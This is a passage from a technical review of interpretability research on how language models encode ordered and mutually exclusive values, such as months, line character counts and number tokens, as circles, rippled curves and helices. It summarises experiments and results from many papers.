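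A linear read-out recovered 98% of the variance of the months from the network's activations. It would need eleven dimensions to recover all of the variance if the months were exclusive and equally common. The network had far more than eleven, so the high score alone doesn't prove that the months shared a few dimensions. But no two months were at right angles, and their order around the circle matched their order in the text.

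Other words lined up with the months they accompany. For example, December adds to the score for "Christmas", which helps when a passage contains both words. The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists every month doesn't produce a false signal for "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative bias prevent false signals from passages that mention December but not Christmas, but they also make "Christmas" harder to detect in unusual contexts. When it was the only word in the input, its output was 0.2 instead of 1.

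Roman numerals are closer to digits than months are, since they are values of a number. In small networks, the first ten numerals also formed an ordered shape. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions of the months moved towards right angles with one another while the numerals were still in order. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences to how often words occur and how strongly they are correlated.

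Here too, the order comes from words that appear in the same passages, such as the numerals of several chapters or monarchs. The months also formed a circle in a small language model, but that model was trained to list every word that had appeared so far, another task with many features present.

An ordered circle can reflect which words occur near each other, even if no token has more than one of the values. It can also form without these correlations if the network has to calculate with the values.

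### Why weight decay favours the circle

Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions. A network that treats interference as noise needs directions of length about 1, so the total for n features is about n. A linear network that uses correlations keeps only the m largest components, and its total is m. For 12 features in two dimensions, the totals are 12 and 2. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, they are 10,000 and 200.

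The text experiments fit this explanation. Words with related meanings clustered strongly in a network with 200 dimensions and less strongly in one with 800. Adding weight decay to the larger network brought the clusters back.

Weight decay favours a tight circle when neighbouring features occur together, but it favours spreading the values over more dimensions when they exclude each other. For exclusive values, the linear solution has small weights but is of little use because it recovers so little of the variance. In the earlier code for twelve exclusive months in a plane, the squared lengths add up to about 90, compared with only 12 for six antipodal pairs in six dimensions.

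### What fixes the order

If correlations determine the order of the features, networks trained from different random starting points should agree on that order. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small linear classifiers. Each input contained evidence for several classes. The network compressed this evidence into m dimensions, then had to pick the class with the most evidence.

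The researchers compared three kinds of data. In the first, the pieces of evidence were independent. In the second, evidence for one class always came with evidence for a partner class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbouring classes tended to have evidence at the same time. For each kind, they trained ten networks and listed the cosines between every pair of class directions in each network. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of networks' lists. A correlation of 1 means that the two networks have the same arrangement of directions, apart from rotations and reflections.

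| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Pairing put partners at right angles but let the rest of the arrangement vary. The cyclic correlations fixed nearly all of the arrangement, including the order around the circle. None of these datasets had mutually exclusive features, since several classes could have evidence on the same input even though only one was the correct answer. But the results suggest that equally common exclusive values would take a different order in each run, because nothing in the data would favor one order over another.

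An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues supports this. They trained networks to classify ten kinds of images and compressed the last layer to two dimensions. Different runs arranged the classes in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99, but were only about 59% accurate. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%. The ten classes were then about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run.

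Each image had only one correct class in both cases, so exclusion can't explain the difference. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the consistent order to confusion between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. A network that is unsure about an image does better if the likely alternatives are neighbours. This also fits an earlier result from Jiang and colleagues, in which cats and dogs got adjacent directions.

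With three values or fewer, the shape can't reveal an order. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental sharing from structural sharing. In incidental sharing, unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural sharing, the arrangement of the features represents a relation between them. The paper illustrates structural sharing with a triangle for rock, paper and scissors, and two opposite directions at right angles to the triangle for heads and tails.

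But a throw of rock-paper-scissors has only one of three results and a coin toss only one of two, so mutual exclusion alone would favour the same shapes. The corners of an equilateral triangle are all the same distance apart, so those distances can't show that rock beats scissors. A circle needs at least four values before some pairs are neighbours and others aren't.

### Which results apply to digits

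The table sorts the experiments by whether features in the same group could occur together.

| Experiment | Present together? | Strength | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, sets of two | never | varies | opposite directions |
| Huang and Hahn, groups of twenty | never | varies | each group shares five dimensions |
| Henighan and colleagues, few examples | never | fixed | regular polygon in any order |
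| Samanta and colleagues, features A and B | less often as the setting rises | varies | opposite in 5% to 48% of networks |
| Prieto and colleagues, cycle of 12 | often for neighbours, rarely for opposites | always 1 | circle, then pairs, then separate axes |
| Prieto and colleagues, words in passages | yes | always 1 | order follows the text |
| Stevinson and colleagues, cyclic classes | often for neighbours | varies | same order in nearly every run |

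Only the top three rows involve strict exclusion. They are good evidence that networks learn to represent exclusive features in shared dimensions, and that they use opposite directions where these are enough. The evidence for packing many values into a plane is narrower, because it comes from memorised examples with no natural order. The values of a count are ordered, though, and a network that adds or compares them can use that order.

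## Ordered values on a curve: how language models store counts

Small errors in a count often have little effect on a language model's predictions. Suppose a model is continuing a text with at most 50 characters per line. After each word it must predict either another word or a newline, so it needs a rough estimate of how many characters the line already contains. If the true count is 20, an estimate of 21 leads to the same prediction, but an estimate of 45 could make the model predict a newline too early.

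In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, keeps this count. The counts from 1 to 150 are mutually exclusive because each token has only one position in its line. Haiku stores them on a curve that bends through about six dimensions, rather than along a straight line or on 150 separate axes.

### Why a line or separate axes would work badly

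The simplest code for a count is a straight line, with neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart. That distance has to exceed the typical noise, so the vector for 150 must be more than 150 times as long as the noise. The scores also become hard to compare. In the earlier one-dimensional code, which stores the number i as x = i, when 150 is stored the correct value scores 11,250 and its neighbours score only half a point less.

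Rescaling vectors before each layer makes this worse, because it turns a straight line into an arc of at most 180° and crowds the points at its far end. For example, suppose the point for count 0 lies 50 steps from the origin and the line is perpendicular to the direction from the origin to that point. Seen from the origin, counts 1 and 2 are 1.1° apart, but 149 and 150 are only 0.1° apart.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, work out how long the longest vector in a one-layer model must be for the model to count the spaces in a text of up to L characters. Softmax attention takes a weighted average of the tokens it reads, so each extra space moves the result by less than the one before. If a single linear read-out must recover the count from this average (after rounding), the longest vector must grow in proportion to L. Rescaling the average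 to a fixed length changes the required growth to L^(3/2), or to L^(3/4) if the network also learns a multiplier for each dimension.

A read-out that compares a separate score for each count doesn't need long vectors, but the gap between the right score and the closest wrong one shrinks as the maximum text length grows. In the classifiers that Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest gap fell from about 0.001 for texts of up to 100 characters to about 0.000001 for texts of up to 1,000.

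Giving every count its own axis avoids long vectors and small margins, but it takes 150 dimensions to represent one quantity. It also discards the order of the counts, so an estimate that is slightly off is no better than one that is far off.

A curve of counts can stay at a constant distance from the origin, so no count needs a long vector. If the curve bends through several dimensions, it can also be much longer than a single circle, which leaves more space between neighboring counts. On a single circle, 150 values would be only 2.4° apart.

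### Deriving the ripples

Gurnee and colleagues derive the shape of such a curve from the similarities its points should have to one another. They place n values evenly around a circle; a count has two ends, but joining them keeps the algebra simple. Each value has a vector of length 1, and the cosine between two vectors, f(d), depends only on the number of steps d between their values. It is 1 at d = 0 and falls to zero within a few steps, so each vector is similar only to those of nearby values.

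The table of all these cosines is a matrix X with f(i − j) in row i and column j. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, a pattern known as circulant. Now multiply X by a wave that rises and falls k times around the circle, with entries cos(2πkj/n). Entry i of the result is

Σⱼ f(i − j) cos(2πkj/n) = λₖ cos(2πki/n)

where λₖ is the sum of f(d) cos(2πkd/n) over all steps d. The sine terms cancel because f is the same in both directions. The wave comes back unchanged apart from the factor λₖ, so it is an eigenvector of X. The same holds for the sine wave with the same k.

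With n dimensions, a network could reproduce X exactly. With fewer, the best approximation (the one with the smallest total squared error) keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a smooth peak these are the slowest waves. The vector for value i then consists of a constant, a cosine and sine that go around once, a cosine and sine that go around twice, and so on. The similarity of two values d steps apart becomes

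(1/n) (λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2πd/n) + 2λ₂ cos(4πd/n) + …)

with as many terms as the dimensions allow.

For example, with 150 values and f falling evenly from 1 to 0 over 15 steps, the first four eigenvalues are 15.0, 14.5, 13.1 and 11.1. The table compares the intended similarity with its best approximations in three and five dimensions, after scaling all vectors back to length 1.

| Steps apart | Intended | Three dimensions | Five dimensions |
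|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.32 | 0.17 |

In five dimensions the peak is narrower, but the similarity no longer falls steadily. It drops below zero at 45 steps and is positive again on the far side of the circle. A few slow waves can't add up to a single narrow peak with nothing around it, so ripples remain elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", a term from signal processing, and the curve itself has matching ripples. In superposition terms, ringing is interference between distant values. It does little harm if the read-out takes the largest score, because the right value still scores highest.

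The same calculation shows why unordered values don't produce such a curve. If each value resembles only itself, f is zero except at d = 0 and every λₖ is 1, so no wave is better than any other. The same was true of the principal components of a one-hot vector.

Faster waves also lengthen the curve. Suppose a code uses the first three waves, with a cosine and a sine for each, and no constant. This takes six dimensions. If all vectors have length 1, the length of the curve is

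2π √((λ₁ + 4λ₂ + 9λ₃)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃))

or about 13, compared with 6.3 for a circle. Neighbouring values are then 5.0° apart instead of 2.4°.

This is still far from the best packing. Six dimensions can fit 72 directions at least 60° apart, and the earlier packing estimate suggests that 150 directions could all be at least about 50° apart. The rippled curve is the best arrangement only if neighbouring values are meant to be similar. This similarity helps when the count is uncertain. The average of the vectors for 41, 42 and 43 lies close to the vector for 42, and a small disturbance turns 42 into 43 or 44. In a tight packing without order, a disturbance large enough to cause an error could turn 42 into 117.

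To check that the ripples don't depend on the use of eigenvectors, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points moving on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more. In three dimensions it resembled the seam of a baseball. The simulation sometimes got stuck in a worse arrangement, but temporarily widening the range of attraction usually fixed this.

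On the curve made of waves, unlike most curves from the simulation, a single matrix can move every value one step forward. The matrix rotates the plane of wave k by 360k/n degrees. A network can therefore add a fixed number to any count in one linear step.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

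The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

A linear regression on the activations explains 98.5% of the variance of the count. The counts could still lie on a bent curve, which can also allow a good linear estimate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that when waves encode a position, a linear map can recover it with a squared error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. The map adds the waves together to approximate a straight slope.

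Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate score for each of the 150 counts. Its root mean square error was about 5 characters, so the activations at a single token don't reliably distinguish 42 from 43. The 95% figure describes averages over many tokens, which hide this scatter. The classifier's scores also showed ringing, meaning that they fell on both sides of the right count and then rose again further away. Over successive layers, the central peak became narrower and the ringing stronger, as the derivation predicts for a more sharply bent curve.

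The researchers used two interventions to test whether Haiku uses these dimensions. In the first, they set the activations in the count subspace to zero at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. Zeroing the subspace could also have disrupted unrelated features stored in the same dimensions, but the narrow effect makes that less likely.

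The second intervention replaced one count with another. The test sentence had an implied limit of 50 characters and had reached 42, so the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the true count and added those for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether Haiku predicted a newline. This is stronger evidence than the first test because it shows that particular points on the curve represent particular counts.

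### Comparing a count with a limit

Haiku also has to compare the count with the line width. It stores the width of each finished line at the newline token, on a second curve of the same kind. An attention head compares the two by applying a matrix to each vector and taking the dot product of the results.

If both quantities lay on a single axis, this dot product would multiply the count by the width, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit. On a curve, the matrices can rotate one set of vectors relative to the other so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. The head then attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. The same matrices work for every width because they shift the whole curve by the same number of steps.

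One such head gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17, so Haiku uses several heads with different shifts. Together they produce a two-dimensional curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of the variance in two components. This curve needs fewer dimensions because it covers a smaller range.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model had to write a ten-word sentence, three attention heads in layer 18 tracked how close the sentence was to its target length. The same heads worked on strings of random characters and DNA sequences, where the model had to infer the target from earlier examples. In these heads, the vectors for the current position and the target length lie on similar curves and match best when the position equals the target. Two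 of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, but Llama comes from a different company, so the curve is less likely to be peculiar to Haiku.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same counts in two ways. The first uses ten sparse features that track the character count, out of a dictionary of 10 million learned by a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The second description is the continuous curve, on which a point's distance along the curve represents the count.

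On the first description, the counts between a few special directions are mixtures, so the averages should have corners near those directions, whereas a smooth curve should have none. When the researchers rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, the result followed the original closely but had slight kinks at the feature directions. This favours describing the activations as a curve that the features approximate.

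If the ten features are real units of the model, a larger dictionary should find the same ten, but if they are only pieces of a smooth curve, it could cut the curve into ever smaller pieces. Dictionaries of different sizes found features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. The researchers suggest this is because the start of the line acts as a fixed point that determines the other ranges. Some features did split, but by line width. For example, three covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but responded differently to long lines or to an approaching limit.

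The curve explains the shift between count and width better than the features do, because one matrix moves every point by the same amount, while the features require a long list of connections between pairs. However, the researchers only knew which quantities to look for after they had found the features. Their early attempts to find the mechanism with probes failed because they were testing for the wrong quantities.

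Neither description treats the counts as 150 on-or-off features. A sparse autoencoder can describe mutually exclusive values, such as these counts, with features that regularly occur together, as the ten features do.

### Where the similarity comes from

The derivation of the curve assumes that neighbouring values are similar. For words, this similarity can come from the training text. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. The table of these co-occurrences is therefore nearly circulant, and word embeddings trained on it contain the same waves. For sequences with two ends, such as years, the embeddings form an open curve whose waves don't fit into the range a whole number of times. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry, including one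 that arranges the stars and planets on a sphere.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics and recalculated the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings), because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August. This adds to Prieto and colleagues' finding about months by showing that the order can survive without any direct evidence of which months are neighbours.

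This explanation fits words for numbers and dates better than character counts. No word in a text states how many characters the line contains, so Haiku must calculate it. Several attention heads in the first layer each estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last newline by the average token length, about four characters. They then adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. The heads produce almost the same outputs for lines of 42 and 44 characters, which probably explains why the vectors for these counts are similar.

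### Which ordered quantities form curves in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the experiment on models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B all had smooth curves, with 94% to 97% of the variance of the averages in three components. GPT-2's shape was much less regular, and a linear probe explained only 36% of the variance in the count, compared with 79% to 87% for the other three. Even the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20% of the newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m reached 64%, so size isn't the main factor. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more.

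In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters. This length probably reflects the range of counts in the test rather than a fixed period. It nearly equals the width of the lines in the test, and when Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, extended the range for Llama-3.1-8B to 300 characters, they found no second turn in the same three dimensions. The codes for number tokens, by contrast, do repeat.

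Todd and colleagues also tested what Llama uses the curve for. On lines of 150 characters, removing the curve's three main components increased the average error in the newline's position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained the model to move its internal averages towards an ideal shape, without training it on its predictions. The table gives the average error over widths of up to 300 characters.

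| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Circle only | 8.2 |
| The count itself, by linear regression | 7.9 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| Correct predictions of the next token | 4.6 |

The helix was the best internal target, but a straight line gave most of the same improvement. The results are stronger evidence that the count matters than that the curve does. Copying only the improved helix into the original model lowered the error just to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix's three dimensions.

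*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looks at other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. It measures how many principal components account for 90% of the variance among the averages for each value.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column of a table | 1 |
| Indentation of program code | 1 to 3 |
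| Row of a table | 1 to 4 |
| Power of ten of a number | 4 to 5, in no clear order |

The averages for the first two have over 90% of their variance in one component, so they lie almost along a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve bends through six dimensions. Bassi and Tomar nevertheless count them as one-dimensional curves like Haiku's. The result for brackets is even weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the single component mostly separates positions outside all brackets from positions inside them. A classifier for the exact depth was right 99% of the time on its training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

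The researchers suggest that the shapes are simple when the current token alone reveals the value, and more complicated when the model must combine information from several tokens. Haiku's character count is a counterexample, because it forms an orderly curve even though it depends on every token since the last newline. Another possible explanation is that a curve needs less bending to represent a short range. The tables in this experiment had at most nine columns, while the lines in the Haiku experiment had up to 150 characters. With larger tables, Gurnee and colleagues found ringing and the baseball-seam shape in Haiku for both rows and columns.

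### Large counts crowd together

The derivation spaces all values evenly, but real models often don't. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra examined two models with about 30 billion parameters and found that the averages for neighbouring large counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for small counts. The models also made more mistakes with large counts.

Shaffy and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in Qwen3-4B when it had to count how often a letter occurred in a list of 256. After the last layer, the average activations for neighbouring counts from 91 to 100 were 45% as far apart as those for counts from 1 to 10. The small counts lay almost on a straight line, while the large counts spread over about seven dimensions. A linear probe, which worked best after the first layer, was exactly right for 77% of the counts from 1 to 10 and 62% of those from 91 to 100.

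Their theory of attention doesn't explain this result. In their one-layer model, large counts crowd together because each new item has a smaller effect on the average. But if the list always has the same length and the model gives equal attention to both kinds of item, the steps between counts are equal. All the lists given to Qwen had the same length, so something else must have caused the crowding.

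Haiku's features also suggest a scale that compresses larger counts, because they cover wider ranges as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with number perception in animals, which also becomes less precise for larger numbers. Such a scale makes sense if the harm of an error depends on its size relative to the count, but for newlines an error of three characters is as harmful at 140 as at 40. Later values also aren't always closer together. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small places recent years of the twentieth century further apart than earlier ones.

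Crowding reduces the margin between neighbouring counts, but this may not fully explain why models miscount long lists, because Bai and Mehrotra could still recover the count with a linear map when the model's answer was wrong. Suppressing some of the late MLP layers improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20%, so those layers were degrading a usable count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar effect in three smaller Llama and Qwen models, where one MLP layer overwrites the correct count shortly before the output.

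*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gives further evidence that some counting errors have causes other than crowding. Several models were much worse at counting lists with an odd number of items than lists with an even number. Crowding increases gradually with the count, so it can't explain why a model would be worse at 21 than at both 20 and 22. Changing the strength of a late MLP layer corrected 20% to 25% of the failures on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in a Gemma model with the same weakness. The difference between odd and even lists disappeared in the largest Qwen and Gemma models when they had to enumerate the items before answering.

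## Number tokens as a combination of periodic codes

An error of one hardly matters when a model estimates how full a line is, but it makes a sum wrong. Llama 3 has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so the vector for a number token has to identify one of 1,000 mutually exclusive values. A curve made of slow waves does this poorly because it puts neighbouring numbers close together. Researchers have found that language models also use faster waves, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Many numbers share the same position on any one of these waves, but a number's positions on several waves together can identify it.

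### Splitting a number into digits

A network can store 417 as three smaller facts: the hundreds digit is 4, the tens digit is 1 and the units digit is 7. Each digit has ten mutually exclusive values, which fit on a circle in two dimensions, so the three digits need six dimensions. With a, b and c as the digits, the direction for a number is

w = (cos 36a°, sin 36a°, cos 36b°, sin 36b°, cos 36c°, sin 36c°) / √3

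Dividing by √3 keeps the total length at 1 and gives each circle a radius of 0.58. Neighbouring digits on each circle are 0.36 apart. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so no two of the 1,000 vectors are closer than that. If all 1,000 numbers were on a single circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers would be 0.006 apart.

The gap between scores improves even more, because it depends on the square of the distance. For a gap of 5, three digit circles need a product of lengths |w||v| of about 79, compared with 253,000 for one circle. The read-out can also be simpler, because the score for a number such as 417 is the sum of one score for each digit. This means 30 digit scores can replace 1,000 number scores.

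In general, k circles with b values each can represent bᵏ numbers in 2k dimensions. If each number's vector has length 1, the closest two vectors are 2 sin(π/b)/√k apart.

| Code for about 1,000 numbers | Dimensions | Distance between the closest vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One circle | 2 | 0.006 |
| Two circles of 32 values | 4 | 0.14 |
| Three circles of ten values | 6 | 0.36 |
| Five circles of four values | 10 | 0.63 |

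The best arrangement of 1,000 directions in six dimensions has a distance of roughly 0.6, according to the earlier packing estimate, so the digit code achieves a little over half the best possible distance. Each extra circle adds only two dimensions and multiplies the number of values by ten, so a million numbers fit in 12 dimensions with a distance of 0.25.

Remainders work as well as digits, so the packing does not depend on base ten. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 identify it among 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 possibilities. Three circles, with 7, 11 and 13 values respectively, would keep all these numbers at least 0.28 apart.

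### Close in value, far apart in the code

The drawback of the extra precision is that distances between vectors no longer follow distances between numbers. For example, 199 and 200 differ in all three digits, but 100 and 200 differ in only one.

A network can reduce this effect by encoding a number as points on circles with different periods instead of as digits. A circle of period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees, so n and n + T share a point. With periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, the point on the circle of period 1,000 moves a little with every number, like the hour hand of a clock, instead of jumping when the hundreds digit changes. The table gives the distances for vectors of length 1.

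| Pair of numbers | One circle | Three digit circles | Periods 10, 100 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 and 418 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 199 and 200 | 0.006 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100 and 150 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The periodic circles remove the jump between 199 and 200, but 100 is still as close to 200 as 417 is to 418, and much closer to 200 than to 150. The smallest disturbance that causes an error can therefore change the number by 1, 10 or 100.

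Neuroscientists have studied the same trade-off in grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* explains that the precision of such a code grows exponentially with the number of cells, but only linearly if each cell fires at a single place. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* reviews a prediction that the spacings form a geometric progression, as the place values of a decimal number do. In the simulations in *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing*, most errors were small, but occasionally the decoded position was in an entirely wrong part of the track. The size of these large errors grew with the size of the environment.

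### Errors that change a single digit

If language models use such codes, their wrong answers should often share most digits with the right answer but be far from it in value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most errors were multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the units digit. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *Pretrained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that 93% of GPT-J's addition errors were multiples of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's.

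These errors don't prove that the numbers have a digit code, because people who forget a carry when adding on paper make the same kind of mistake. A comparison task avoids this problem. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. The model was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If it had compared positions along a line, differences in the hundreds should have been much easier to notice than differences in the units.

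### Digit circles and helices

Levy and Geva looked for the digit circles directly by training linear maps from a number's activations to a point on a circle, with a separate map for each digit. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and the other 200 for testing. These probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20%. Mistral's digit code is less surprising than Llama's because Mistral has one token per digit.

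A probe for a single circle of 2,000 values was right less than 1% of the time, but a large, imprecise circle could still exist alongside the digit circles. It would fail this test because the angle has to be accurate to within 0.09° to identify one of 2,000 values, compared with 18° for a digit circle.

Levy and Geva also gave Llama problems such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated its circular code for one digit by half a turn. Rotating the code for the 7, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Moving the activations along a straight number line instead gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways.

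Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted one shape to the whole number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly added pairs of numbers below 100 in 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of cases. In GPT-J, the activations for number tokens had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers up to 99, their largest principal component was also nearly a straight line. The researchers combined both patterns in the list

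B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and fitted a matrix C so that CB(a) came as close as possible to the activations for the number a. A line and one circle together form a helix, so they call the full shape a generalised helix.

Goodfire researchers also found such circles in Llama. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls it an open question why a model would need circles with shorter periods when the circle of period 100 already gives every number below 100 its own point. It suggests that the circle of period 100 is imprecise, and the distances between points support this. On a single circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.06 apart. Four equally large circles, with the combined vector still of length 1, keep all 100 numbers at least 0.31 apart. The closest pairs are then numbers that differ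 by ten, because only the circle of period 100 separates them. Enlarging that circle would separate them better, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with longer periods were larger in GPT-J.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with the fitted helix for a. They then measured how much this raised the score of the right answer to a + b. The table gives the largest effect in any layer.

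| Replacement for the number's activations | Rise in the score of the right sum |
|---|---|
| The true activations for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix restored most of the effect, and nearly all of its contribution came from the circles. A polynomial, which describes a smooth, non-repeating curve, did less than half as well. Helices fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the helix's success isn't just due to the flexibility of its formula. But for some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 and rounding down, the principal components worked better than the helix, so the number's activations must contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

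Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared several shapes in the same three models at the equals sign, just before the answer. When the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a helix whose radius changes with the number. This refines the earlier account, but the study also shows that researchers can easily assign a shape to the wrong quantity. For example, the units digit of an answer depends on the digits of the numbers in the problem, so its circle may only reflect the circles of those digits. After removing the effects of such related quantities, the researchers classified 81% of 1,330 shapes as inherited from them. Only 46 met all four criteria: a probe could find the quantity, it had a definite shape, the shape was its own, and the model's output depended on it. The criteria are strict, and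 the researchers regard the count as conservative.

### Sine waves in the embeddings

Each number token has only one embedding, so a probe could memorise all 1,000 embeddings without showing that they share a structure. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a probe can name numbers missing from its training data. The probe maps an embedding to 100 dimensions and compares the result with a vector for each of the 1,000 numbers, which it builds from a fixed table of sines and cosines. If the embeddings follow the same waves, what the probe learns from some numbers will apply to the rest.

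The researchers trained the probe on 95% of the numbers at a time and tested it on the other 5%. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in most models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It was more accurate than probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

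The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet it made errors in only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. Accurate arithmetic evidently doesn't require regular waves in the embeddings, although later layers could still create them.

There is some evidence that irregular embeddings cause errors in the other models. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe failed on the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted these four embeddings to fit the waves, the error rate in additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. They also report that up to 41% of a model's addition errors involved a number the probe could not read. This is harder to interpret, because if the probe fails on many numbers, those numbers will appear in many errors by chance.

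In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the same families. The 63 strongest of about 500 possible frequencies were the same in every model, although they chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement. They also tested number tokens in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most layers of six models, their probes identified more than 90% of the numbers they had not been trained on. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers too. But probes trained only on arithmetic problems worked poorly on ordinary sentences.

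### The disputed evidence for logarithmic spacing

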